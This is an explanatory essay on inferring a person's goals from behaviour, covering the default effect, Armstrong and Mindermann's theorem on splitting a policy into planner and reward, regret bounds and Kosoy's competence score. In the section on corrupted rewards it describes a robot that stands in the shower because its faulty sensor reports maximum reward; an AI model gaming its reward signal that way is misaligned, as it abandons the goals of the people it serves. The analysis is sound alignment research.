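The default effect is well documented. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The effect was usually in the same direction, as expected of a systematic bias. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. The size of the effect varied widely and was larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones.

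An average effect of this size might not be enough for the error to outscore the true goal. If someone always chooses the cheaper option when there is no default, and defaults make her 27 percentage points less likely to do so, she keeps about five of the 20 ticked boxes. Thrift then scores much higher than a preference for keeping defaults.

Some individual experiments found larger effects. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes one in which 79% of participants agreed to donate when they had to choose actively, but only 42% did when the default was not to donate. If the 42% would all have agreed under active choice too, the default stopped 37 out of every 79 willing donors, or 47%, just short of the half that the rival needs. The paper adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

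But these are percentages of people, and absorption depends on how often one person makes the same mistake. Everyone might keep about a quarter of the defaults that go against their interests, or about a quarter of people might keep all of them while the rest keep none. Comparing an opt-in group with an opt-out group would show the same 27-point gap either way. In the first case, thrift would outscore the error for everybody. In the second, it would do so for most people, but those who keep every such default would be in the position of the woman with the 49-bit error.

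Keeping a default isn't always a mistake. Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three mechanisms: people may take the default as a recommendation, see it as the status quo, or find it easier than changing anything. Someone who trusts the recommendation may be choosing sensibly given what she knows. Someone who would rather pay a little more than read another form values something about the default, so the "rival" would be partly right about her. The example avoids this problem by stipulating that the woman wants only to save money, but we couldn't assume that about a real customer.

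Several other biases are also likely to be absorbed into the inferred goals. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. An observer who doesn't account for forgetting might conclude that she intends to reset them. Someone who always allows too little time for a journey could seem to enjoy arriving late. Anchoring is a less obvious case. An irrelevant number pushes the price a person will pay up or down, so a rival utility function would have to assign higher utility to paying more after seeing a high number. Such a function can be written down, but the effect is a matter of degree and the full pattern is complicated.

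The smoker fits the condition closely. She smokes every day, the habit is easy to describe, and the stakes are at least as high as those of her other daily choices. Suppose she makes four healthy choices a day and smokes one cigarette, all weighted equally, so that her record has the same proportions as the 100-choice example. The rival overtakes her true utility function on the seventh day if saying that she values the cigarette takes 20 bits, and in less than five months if it takes 500.

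## The no-free-lunch theorem for rationality and reward

The competence score went wrong on the thrifty woman even with 1,000 of her choices. It relied on an assumption about how people err, namely that the better a policy serves someone's goals, the more likely they are to follow it. Could we drop that assumption and use machine learning to learn her biases and her goals together? Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, sums up the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

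In a 2018 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for an observer with far better information than any real one. The observer knows the woman's entire policy and exactly how the world responds to each action. Watching her longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict everything she does. The observer's only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

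### Splitting a policy in two

In the formal version, the world consists of a set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for moving from one state to the next. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. The woman's policy π picks one action in each state, and a planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with her if p(R) = π. A state can include everything that has happened to her so far, so her action can depend on her past.

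Suppose the smoker faces five situations, each with two options. She fastens her seat belt, keeps her dentist's appointment, cooks vegetables, looks before crossing the road, and smokes. Together, these choices form one of 32 possible policies.

Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so p(R) = π. The smoker could therefore have a reward for health, for smoking, or for getting run over, and in each case some planner would lead her to do exactly what she does.

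The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner produces π for at least one reward function, then by definition some reward function is compatible with it. This condition excludes a few planners, such as one that produces a policy of refusing cigarettes whatever the reward, but no reward function is ever excluded.

The problem also arises when we consider all possible planners, not just the rather silly one used in the proof. Suppose there are 32 possible reward functions for the smoker, one for each way of deciding which option is better in each situation. A planner is then a table that assigns a policy to each reward function, and there are 32³² such tables. For any given reward function, exactly one table in 32 assigns her actual policy to it. An observer who considers all planners equally likely therefore gives her behaviour a probability of 1/32 under every reward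 function, so watching her doesn't change the observer's opinion about her goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in general terms. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. They describe the result as an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless we add a further assumption. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

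The comparison with Hume is a little loose. What the smoker wants is arguably a fact about her, and there may be evidence for it outside her behaviour, such as how her brain reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this possibility in an appendix with a poker player. Their result is narrower than Hume's claim, since it concerns only what follows from a policy. But an assumption that links behaviour to goals still has to come from outside the policy, and they call it a *normative assumption*.

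### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that doesn't know the woman's reward function can't do very well in the worst case, even if it chooses a cautious policy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, the robot discovers that standing in the shower makes its sensor report the maximum reward. If the sensor is faulty there, the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes. But as far as the robot can tell, the reward for baking cakes might be the faulty one, and the shower might really be as good as the sensor reports.

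Their measure of failure is *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent could have collected and the reward it did collect. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, where V is the expected total reward from state s and V* is the highest value that any policy achieves,

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

The theorem is that for any policy π the agent might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s))

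For every policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

In their proof, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with a mirror image in which good and bad are swapped. The error in the signal is also swapped, so the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds and must behave the same way in both. Its gains in one world are losses in the other, so it can't have low regret in both.

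Suppose that on each of 30 days the smoker's assistant can either bring her cigarettes or help her go without, and that the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it brings cigarettes on 10 days, its regret is 40 if she wants them and 20 if she wants to quit. The two figures add up to 60 however many days it picks, so the larger one is always at least 30. The assistant can achieve 30 by alternating. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem. In its simplest case, the reward might lie in either of two states, and the agent's best strategy is again to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

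An assistant that commits to one inferred reward function can incur more than half the maximum regret. If it maximises R when the true reward is −R, it brings about the outcome the person likes least, and its regret is the full difference between the best and worst outcomes. In the example, a woman who wants to quit smoking gets cigarettes on all 30 days, and the regret is 60.

These are worst cases over every possible reward function, including many that no human has ever had, so they don't show that a typical assistant would fail this badly. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection to the true reward. They take the result as a reason to specify what the connection is. But they also prove that agents that try to correct for the faulty signal can have nearly maximal regret even under strong simplifying assumptions.

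One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought it contributed little here, because the planner plays the same role as the faulty signal and the theorem carries over with hardly any work. This seems right, and the published paper credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer considered the paper's other half, on simplicity, the novel and important part.

### Explanations that fit perfectly

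No-free-lunch results usually no longer apply once we prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Theorem 1 treats every planner equally, however contrived, and nobody thinks about people that way. A *simplicity prior* formalises the preference for simplicity by halving the weight of a planner-reward pair for every extra bit in its description. We might expect contrived pairs to have long descriptions and a sensible account of the smoker to have a fairly short one.

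But some very bad explanations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate, and prove in Lemma 6 that each is compatible with any policy π:

- **(p_π, 0)** combines an *indifferent planner*, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The smoker doesn't care about anything. She fastens her belt and lights her cigarette because that is what she does.
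- **(p_g, R_π)** combines a *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The smoker is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, cigarette included.
- **(−p_g, −R_π)** combines an *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of R_π. The smoker hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

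The planner −p maps a reward function R to the policy that p produces for −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs therefore cancel, and −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

The same method works for the sensible explanation. Suppose the smoker's reward function assigns 1 to the healthier option and 0 to the other. Her planner picks the option with the higher reward, except when a cigarette is on offer, when it picks the lower one. This exception is a crude stand-in for present bias. Negating both the planner and the reward function gives the same choices, but now they belong to a woman who wants to be unhealthy and fails except when she smokes.

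| Planner | Reward for belt on / belt off | Reward for smoking / refusing | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Keep her belt on and help her quit |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Keep her belt on and bring her cigarettes |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Take her belt off and help her quit |
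| Present-biased, negated | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Take her belt off and bring her cigarettes |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, but an assistant could choose any possible combination of belt and cigarette, depending on which pair it used.

### Why the simplest pair needn't be the right one

Proposition 7 in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that the three degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair compatible with the policy π. Applying the shortest pair's planner to its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code then produce the indifferent planner or the reward for following π. A program for each degenerate pair therefore needs only the program for the shortest pair and a short addition. If the shortest pair takes 1,000 bits and the additions take at most 50, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,050.

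This depends on the additions being short in the chosen programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if certain operations on planners and rewards never add more than c bits to the description length. The operations include applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into a planner that ignores its input, turning a policy into a reward for following it, and negating both parts of a planner-reward pair. This is a modest requirement. The greedy planner, for example, only needs a loop that runs through the actions and keeps track of the best one so far.

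A condition like this is necessary because someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward function have the code "0" and every other pair takes millions of bits. Simplicity would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had written it into the language. Less blatantly, a language could have built-in terms for temptation, habit and regret, so that a sensible account of the smoker might be short, but choosing those terms would itself be a normative assumption. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann settle for a value of c that seems intuitively low enough.

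The size of c matters. Suppose the sensible pair is the shortest, at 1,000 bits, and a degenerate pair takes 1,050. Both are among the simplest by the definition in Proposition 7, but the simplicity prior makes the sensible pair 2⁵⁰ times as probable, or about a quadrillion times. The proposition therefore shows only that the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the sensible pair, and that they are shorter than it if it is more than c bits longer than the shortest pair. The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regret bound raised a similar problem with the submitted version, noting that the constant could be large and asking for an upper limit. The current version doesn't give one.

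By Proposition 8, if (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is (−p, −R), and their description lengths differ by at most c bits, because negating both parts of either pair gives the other. So whatever a person's true planner and reward function are, and however long their description is, there is a pair of similar length with the opposite goals. As we saw, an assistant that acts on that pair has the largest possible regret for the person's true reward function.

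In most languages, simplicity probably still favours the original slightly, because the minus signs in the negated pair take a few bits to write. But this difference depends more on the language than on the smoker. Engineers often describe a system by a quantity it minimises, and in a language whose basic search routine looks for the lowest number, the negated pair could be shorter.

Hardly anybody believes that people reliably do the opposite of what they want, and assuming that they don't is enough to exclude the negated pair. This assumption is reasonable, but it is about planners and doesn't come from the behaviour or the simplicity prior.

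Excluding negated goals also doesn't help with the rival utility functions that outscored the true ones earlier. A sensible account of the thrifty woman has a reward for saving money and a planner that takes the best option but keeps any default. The rival account moves the rule about defaults from the planner to the reward function. If stating that rule takes 20 bits, the bits move with it and the total length stays about the same. A simplicity prior over pairs therefore gives almost the same score to the account where keeping defaults is her mistake and the one where it is her goal. This is better than the competence score, which favoured the rival by 49 bits, but an assistant still can't use it to decide whether to untick the boxes.

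*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the paper, goes further and claims that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational. Proposition 7 supports only the weaker claim that this explanation and several others are almost equally simple.

### Counting running time and other repairs

Degenerate pairs may be short to write but slow to run. The greedy planner has to compute R_π for every available action, each time running the whole policy to check whether it prescribes that action. We might hope that a penalty on running time would exclude this pair.

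Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind in Appendix A. Both add the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward function. One also adds the running time, and the other adds its logarithm. According to Proposition 10, neither solves the problem. The indifferent planner does not use the reward function, so running it takes no longer than running the policy, and the result for this pair still holds.

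The greedy pair needs the extra assumption that the planner receives the program that computes the reward, not just the numbers it returns. A slightly longer planner can then check whether the program is just a wrapper around a policy and, if so, run the policy once and copy the result. The anti-greedy pair can use the same shortcut. The proof is only a sketch. The shortcut hardly matters under the logarithmic measure, because without it the planner would run the policy once for each action, and 1,000 runs instead of one add only 10 bits.

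Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the smoker is indifferent to everything on even dates and wants exactly what she does on odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this sort they have heard come from a desire to escape the theorem rather than from a principled view of what planners and rewards are like.

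### What remains a conjecture

The results up to this point are theorems or close to it, but the claim that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture (Conjecture 9 in the paper), supported by qualitative arguments. "Sensible" here means agreeing with human judgements about rationality, which nobody knows how to define formally. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, because we could then search for the pair that best met it.

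Their first argument, which came up earlier with anchoring, is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about biases. From a planner and a reward function we can calculate the regret of a person's policy in each state, which shows where she goes wrong and by how much. For a real person this would be a long and irregular list. For the degenerate pairs it is trivial. The regret is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and always the same for the anti-greedy one. (A footnote in the paper gives the last figure as −1 per step, but by the paper's own definition it is +1, since regret can't be negative.)

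This shows that a sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy itself, which it would have to be to lose to the degenerate pairs. Suppose the smoker's brain works by applying a flawed planner to a set of values. The shortest program for her behaviour might then do the same, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as any pair can be. The degenerate pairs would have to include that program to reproduce her policy, so they would be slightly longer. Even very complex biases wouldn't affect the comparison, because any program that predicts what she does has to account for their effects.

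Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair of planner and reward contains information that isn't in the policy, because judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their own values can even vary with the order of the questions. So a particular split of a policy into planner and reward partly reflects the culture, personality and recent conversations of the person who made it.

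This is a stronger argument, because information that isn't in the policy must make the pair longer. But it works best against a complete and precise decomposition. Americans and Indians may explain a theft differently and still agree that the smoker doesn't want lung cancer. An assistant might need only the large features that nearly everyone agrees on. These might take few extra bits, or none if the shortest program for her behaviour already represents her goals.

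The last argument is that people have tried to understand human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for inferring goals from behaviour. The most explicit attempt, the economic theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an often acceptable approximation, though it can't handle someone who fails to achieve a goal she could have achieved. They describe the failure to find a simple method as indicative, not as proof. Philosophers and economists weren't searching through short computer programs, so their failure is fairly weak evidence that no short program exists.

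The same reviewer identified the complexity of the sensible pair as the key assumption. The submitted version made it a condition in a formal theorem, and the reviewer found this condition strong, unjustified and apparently adjusted to make the proof work. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation persuaded the reviewer to raise the score, and the current version states the claim as an informal conjecture. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human irrationality without testing a single human. That complaint is fair for Conjecture 9, which is about people, but Theorem 1 and the two propositions about complexity hold for any policy, so they don't need human data. It seems that no one has published a proof or refutation of the conjecture.

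### Why more environments don't help

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't determine a reward function, but the older ambiguities are milder. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide them into two kinds. The first, *representational unidentifiability*, arises because some changes to a reward function, such as adding the same constant to every reward or doubling them all, never affect behaviour. They also include constant reward functions, which no observation can rule out because an agent who values everything equally could do anything.

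*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two different goals would lead the agent to behave the same way in the environment we observe. Suppose a fully rational woman smokes only when her colleagues go outside to smoke. She may want the nicotine or the company. We can find out which by watching her on a day when her colleagues are away. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove this kind of ambiguity, apart from the constant rewards.

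When the environment is fixed, a further ambiguity survives however much data we collect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem, which goes back to work in economics from 2002. We can pick any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where β is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The agent receives a bonus for arriving in a state and pays it back on leaving, so the best course of action stays the same.

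These results depend on knowing the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally, and the lecture note assumes a particular form of noisy rationality. Most of the field, including its counterpart in economics, also assumes a known planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes them as inferring preferences on the assumption that people are rational, with random shocks that make their choices look probabilistic to an observer.

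Even when we don't know the planner, observing someone in more environments can rule out particular explanations. In the town where shops sell cigarettes only to people who ordered them a week ahead, a present-biased smoker who values her health wouldn't place an order, but a flawless planner who simply likes cigarettes would. If the smoker moves there and doesn't order any, we can rule out the second explanation. But a flawless planner who likes only cigarettes bought on the day would also have ordered none. The smoker's policy now covers two towns, and Theorem 1 still applies to it. Requiring her reward function to be the same in both towns would exclude some explanations of this type, but the theorem would still hold because the planner could depend on the town.

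Observing behaviour can never distinguish between two pairs that predict the same behaviour everywhere. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two explanations only if they gave it different probabilities, and these pairs never do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle in exactly the way that general relativity predicts. Any experiment that refuted the angel theory would also refute general relativity. This is harmless in physics, because we can use either theory to make the same predictions. But when two sets of preferences predict the same behaviour, an AI that maximises one may do something terrible according to the other.

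In the comments below the essay, one reader offers heroin as an example. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may not really want it, so an AI might reasonably classify drinking it as a mistake. But a person who tried heroin would probably then act as though she wanted it, so an AI could equally well classify her avoidance of heroin as the mistake. Both accounts can fit everything she does if each is paired with a suitable model of her irrationality.

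This also explains why more data made the inference about the thrifty woman worse. The rival utility function gained about 0.72 bits with each new choice, but that gain came entirely from the planner built into the competence score, which her behaviour could neither confirm nor refute. If we instead compare full planner-reward pairs that each predict all of her choices, the odds between them stay at their prior values.

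One of the reviewers objected that existing methods for inferring rewards perform well enough in practice despite the ambiguity, and there is good evidence for this in some areas. Rawat and Rust describe a system trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, which inferred how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most drivers are reasonably good at choosing a route, so assuming that they are nearly rational introduces little error. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems. Their result matters most where people repeatedly make the same mistake, as the smoker does.

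### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly accept the theorem and ask what they can recover under particular assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats that behaviour doesn't determine the reward without a correct model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to settle it in general. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world. It asks which actions an AI might take in new circumstances when several world models fit its past behaviour.

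*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much reward inference depends on the assumed planner when a person is still learning to act well. If we assume only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, we can find out which action she prefers in each state, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. If we assume instead that she is Boltzmann-rational, we can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visits each state. The extra knowledge comes from the stronger assumption, which, according to the paper, doesn't describe people well because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of every action without error.

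*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also assumes that players are at least approximately optimal. Even then the exact reward can be impossible to recover, so the paper aims for one that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour. That goal is sensible for predicting what the players will do, but for the smoker, a reward for cigarettes would meet it as well as a reward for health.

Kosoy's competence score is also an assumption about planners, and she argues that it is strong enough to exclude all three degenerate pairs.

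## Which false readings a competence score rules out, and which it leaves

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, even one that makes the smoker do the opposite of what she wants. A competence score restricts us to planners that tend to choose better policies over worse ones. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that behaviour can then reveal a utility function, if we also penalise complexity. She presents this as the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, which she summarises as saying that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible.

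She adds that her assumptions are less behaviourist than they seem, because she wants a person's "policy" to include more than an observer can see. But the scoring works the same way whatever the policy includes, so we can test the scoring on visible choices.

### Scoring the degenerate readings

Kosoy works through only one of the three degenerate pairs, the one in which a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. We can score the other two the same way. The thrifty woman chose the cheaper option 80 times out of 100 and left a box ticked for the expensive one the other 20 times. Suppose thrift takes 30 bits to describe, the rule about defaults adds 20, and a function that is zero everywhere takes 5 (these lengths are invented).

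The zero function totals −5, like the flat function earlier, and thrift totals 30.7 − 30 = 0.7. Thrift's lead over the zero function is small here, but it grows to about 258 bits after she has made 1,000 choices in the same proportions.

The reverse of thrift gives a point for each expensive option she chooses, so she earns 20 points out of 100. Nearly all policies do at least as well, so her competence score is less than a billionth of a bit. The anti-greedy pair has a slightly different reward function, which penalises her for doing what she did. She gets the lowest possible value under that function, so her competence is exactly zero, and the description is as long as that of her whole policy.

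The exact-copy function, which rewards only her precise list of choices, roughly breaks even under ADAM, and Kosoy rejects it for that reason. It does much better with a uniform policy prior, because it scores all 100 bits while the list takes only about 50 bits to describe as "take the cheaper option and keep any default".

The last column of the table uses ADAM's description lengths and assumed lengths of 5 bits for the simplest policy, 30 for "take the cheaper option" and 50 for her own policy.

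| What she supposedly wants | Description length | Total score, uniform prior | Total score, description lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save money | 30 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Nothing | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| To waste money | 30 | −30 | −25 |
| The opposite of everything she did | 50 | −50 | −45 |
| Exactly what she did | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| To save money and keep defaults | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both versions clearly rule out the two reversed readings. But ADAM gives the zero function and the exact copy the same score as thrift. Kosoy's candidates are the functions that score at or near the highest score, so the exact copy is ruled out only if some other function scores well above zero, and none does in this example.

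In the uniform column, the exact copy ties with the rival because the two hardly differ here. Over these 100 choices, a woman who wants to save money and keep defaults would want exactly what she did. Random mistakes would separate the exact copy from the rival. If she also made five scattered mistakes among the 80 other choices, the exact copy would gain about 26 bits of competence over the rival, but listing the mistakes would take about 25 bits, plus a few more to state how many there are.

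### Why the rival survives

A competence score rules out the reversed readings because the person serves them badly, and the zero function because she can't serve it well or badly. It doesn't rule out the rival reading, which adds her bias to her goals, because she serves those goals well. The complexity penalty doesn't rule it out either, because the penalty for the extra rule applies only once, while the reading's score improves every time the bias operates.

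The problem may be that the score trades one bit of competence for one bit of description. We could use a different rate by multiplying the competence score by some number λ before subtracting the description length. If a utility function ranks all policies without ties, this amounts to assuming that the chance of following the *r*-th best policy is proportional to 1/*r*^λ. A small λ means that a person's goals only weakly influence what she does.

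Thrift beats the zero function when 30.7λ is more than 25, or λ is above 0.81. The rival beats thrift when 69.3λ is more than 20, or λ is above 0.29. So any λ high enough for us to detect that she cares about money also makes us conclude that she cares about defaults. Thrift never wins, because the zero function wins when λ is below 0.45 and the rival wins when it is above.

If the rule about defaults took more than about 56 bits, thrift would win for some values of λ. But λ has to be smaller as the record gets longer. With a 100-bit rule, λ = 1 works for 100 choices, while for 1,000 choices λ has to be between about 0.09 and 0.14. For any positive λ fixed in advance, the rival eventually overtakes thrift if the bias continues.

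### Better than chance

The assumption that people serve their goals better than chance excludes the reversed readings. If we replace "at least as well" in the competence score with "at most as well", we assume instead that people serve their goals worse than chance. The desire to waste money then gets the 30.7 bits that thrift had, and a desire to waste money and untick every box gets 100. Her choices are the same as before, and we cannot tell from them which version of the formula to use.

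Kosoy proposes inferring a person's goals from behaviour, simplicity and a general assumption of competence. That assumption is normative by Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, because it concerns rationality and behaviour alone can't establish it. Their theorem, which shows that behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to infer goals, still stands. Kosoy offers a way to proceed despite it by adding an assumption, so both could be right.

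This assumption is fairly modest. It doesn't require a list of biases, and hardly anyone would defend the alternative. Kosoy also argues for something like it, though in reply to people who say that humans aren't really agents. She points out that alignment is a normative problem from the start, because when we ask whether an AI is good or safe, or which design to choose, we are already treating ourselves as agents with more or less well-defined values. She calls this the "anthroposinepic view", from the Greek for "human" and "coherent".

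She compares it to talking about the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can do even though the concept isn't perfectly well defined, since it's unclear which particles belong to the sun. This seems a good reason to assume that the thrifty woman has goals and some skill in pursuing them, but it doesn't settle whether keeping defaults is one of those goals. Astronomers who drew the sun's edge slightly differently would still agree closely about its centre, whereas counting the defaults as a goal or not determines what an assistant should do about every ticked box.

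The assumption also works against people who are bad at getting what they want. When the competence score for a goal is lower than the length of its description, the total is negative, and a utility function that values nothing will usually be rated more probable. Suppose another woman wants to save money but picks the cheaper option only 65 times out of 100, with no pattern in her mistakes. Her competence score is about 9 bits, far below the 30 bits it takes to describe thrift. Under this method, it is tens of thousands of times more probable that she wants nothing than that she wants to save money. She would need to make about 330 choices at the same accuracy before the two became equally probable.

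This is the right answer for a rock. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* remarks that there is "no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". But a person can want something and still fail at it. If we looked only at the smoker's 30 days of cigarettes, we would credit her with no competence at quitting, however much she wanted to quit.

### Which policies should we compare her with?

The competence score is relative to a policy prior, and both of the obvious choices have serious problems.

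An early reader of PreDCA asked about a uniform prior over all sequences of actions. Once the number of actions exceeds the number of bits needed to specify a person's brain, the reader suggested, the method would conclude that the person wants to act exactly as that brain would. This is the exact-copy function again, with the brain as a compact description of the behaviour.

We can work out when it wins. Suppose a person faces *n* equally important two-way choices and gets a fraction *e* of them wrong according to her true utility function U, with *e* below one half. The number of policies with that many mistakes or fewer is roughly 2^(nH(e)), where H is the *binary entropy*:

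H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

There are 2ⁿ policies in total, so her competence score under U is about n − nH(e). Under the exact copy it is n. The description of the exact copy is about as long as that of her policy π, so its total is n − K(π), compared with n − nH(e) − K(U) for the true function. The exact copy therefore wins when

nH(e) > K(π) − K(U)

The exact copy's score becomes positive when the reader's condition, n > K(π), is met, but beating the true utility function can require a larger *n*. At an error rate of 20%, H(e) is about 0.72, so *n* has to be about 1.4 times the difference in description length. At 1%, it has to be about 12 times the difference. A person who never makes a mistake can't be misread in this way, because H(0) = 0.

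If the mistakes are truly random, the list of them grows as fast as the exact copy's gain, as it did for the thrifty woman's slips. But a policy that comes from a brain can't contain unlimited randomness of this kind. Suppose the program for her behaviour is a billion bits longer than her utility function. At an error rate of 1%, the exact copy needs about 12.4 billion choices to win. A policy can include that many because it covers situations that never arise, and a sequence of just 33 yes-or-no observations leads to more than 17 billion possible situations along the way. Unless noise enters from outside the program, every mistake in a full policy follows from that same finite program, so even her odd slips eventually have a description shorter than a list.

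The calculation assumes that all these situations matter equally. If they don't, we replace nH(e) with the logarithm of the number of policies that do at least as well as hers under U, but the comparison is otherwise the same.

A simplicity prior prevents the exact copy from winning this way. It gives her own policy a probability of about 2^(−K(π)), so no utility function can give her a competence score much higher than K(π). The exact copy's score therefore can't exceed its own complexity by much.

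However, it can also prevent the true utility function from winning. The health function and thrift both scored close to zero under ADAM, and this wasn't just because the examples were easy. Suppose that a computer program can find the best policy for any utility function U and any beliefs M that we give it. The program needs U, M and some planning code, which takes a fixed number of bits, *c*. The best policy does at least as well as the person does, so

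min K(π′) ≤ K(best policy for U and M) ≤ K(U, M) + c

ADAM subtracts K(U, M) from the left side, so no interpretation of anyone's behaviour can score above *c*. The variant based on a share of policies has the same limit, up to another constant, because the best policy alone contributes a share of about 2^(−K(U, M) − c). If utility depends on an unlimited future, a planner may only approximate the best policy, but a very close approximation adds few bits.

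This argument doesn't apply to AIXI, since the Solomonoff prior isn't computable. Kosoy explains in a reply to a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we can't compute how well a policy performs under this prior, though we can approximate it if we know some bits of Chaitin's constant. This constant is the probability that a randomly generated program eventually stops, and its first *k* bits are enough to work out which programs of up to *k* bits stop. Including those bits makes the planner longer, so the limit of *c* bits no longer holds.

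The same loophole allows some computable policies to have high scores. One example is the policy of the shortest program that outperforms every policy with a program of 1,000 bits or fewer. Almost all of that program's length counts towards agency by construction. But the extra bits presumably encode information about which programs halt, which isn't what makes one shopper more careful than another.

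To measure human competence, then, the score has to count computing time, as Kosoy proposes. Suppose each doubling of a program's running time adds one bit. Making 100 separate price comparisons adds about 7 bits. If the choices affected one another so much that finding the best plan required trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, planning would add about 100 bits. So with a limit on computing, most of the evidence about goals would come from difficult things that people do well, and choosing the cheaper of two options would count for little.

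Kosoy says that a realistic version should be based on a "frugal universal prior", roughly a counterpart of the Solomonoff prior that an agent with limited computing power could use. No satisfactory prior of this kind exists yet. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that some priors let an agent learn to act almost optimally in a reasonable time, but they assume that no mistake is irreversible, usually have no preference for simplicity, and are too limited to describe the real world. The assumption about mistakes would already be a problem for the smoker, since lung cancer is often irreversible. In a later review of the post, Kosoy wrote that her work on a related goal, "frugal compositional languages", had some interesting preliminary results but that the problem was still very much open.

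### Is the best utility function unique?

Even with a good policy prior, we would need to know that the top-ranked candidates agree about what the person wants. If two utility functions have nearly the same score, changing the programming language could reverse their order. Kosoy thinks the inferred utility function is unlikely to be stable for an arbitrary policy, but expects it to be stable for a highly agentic one.

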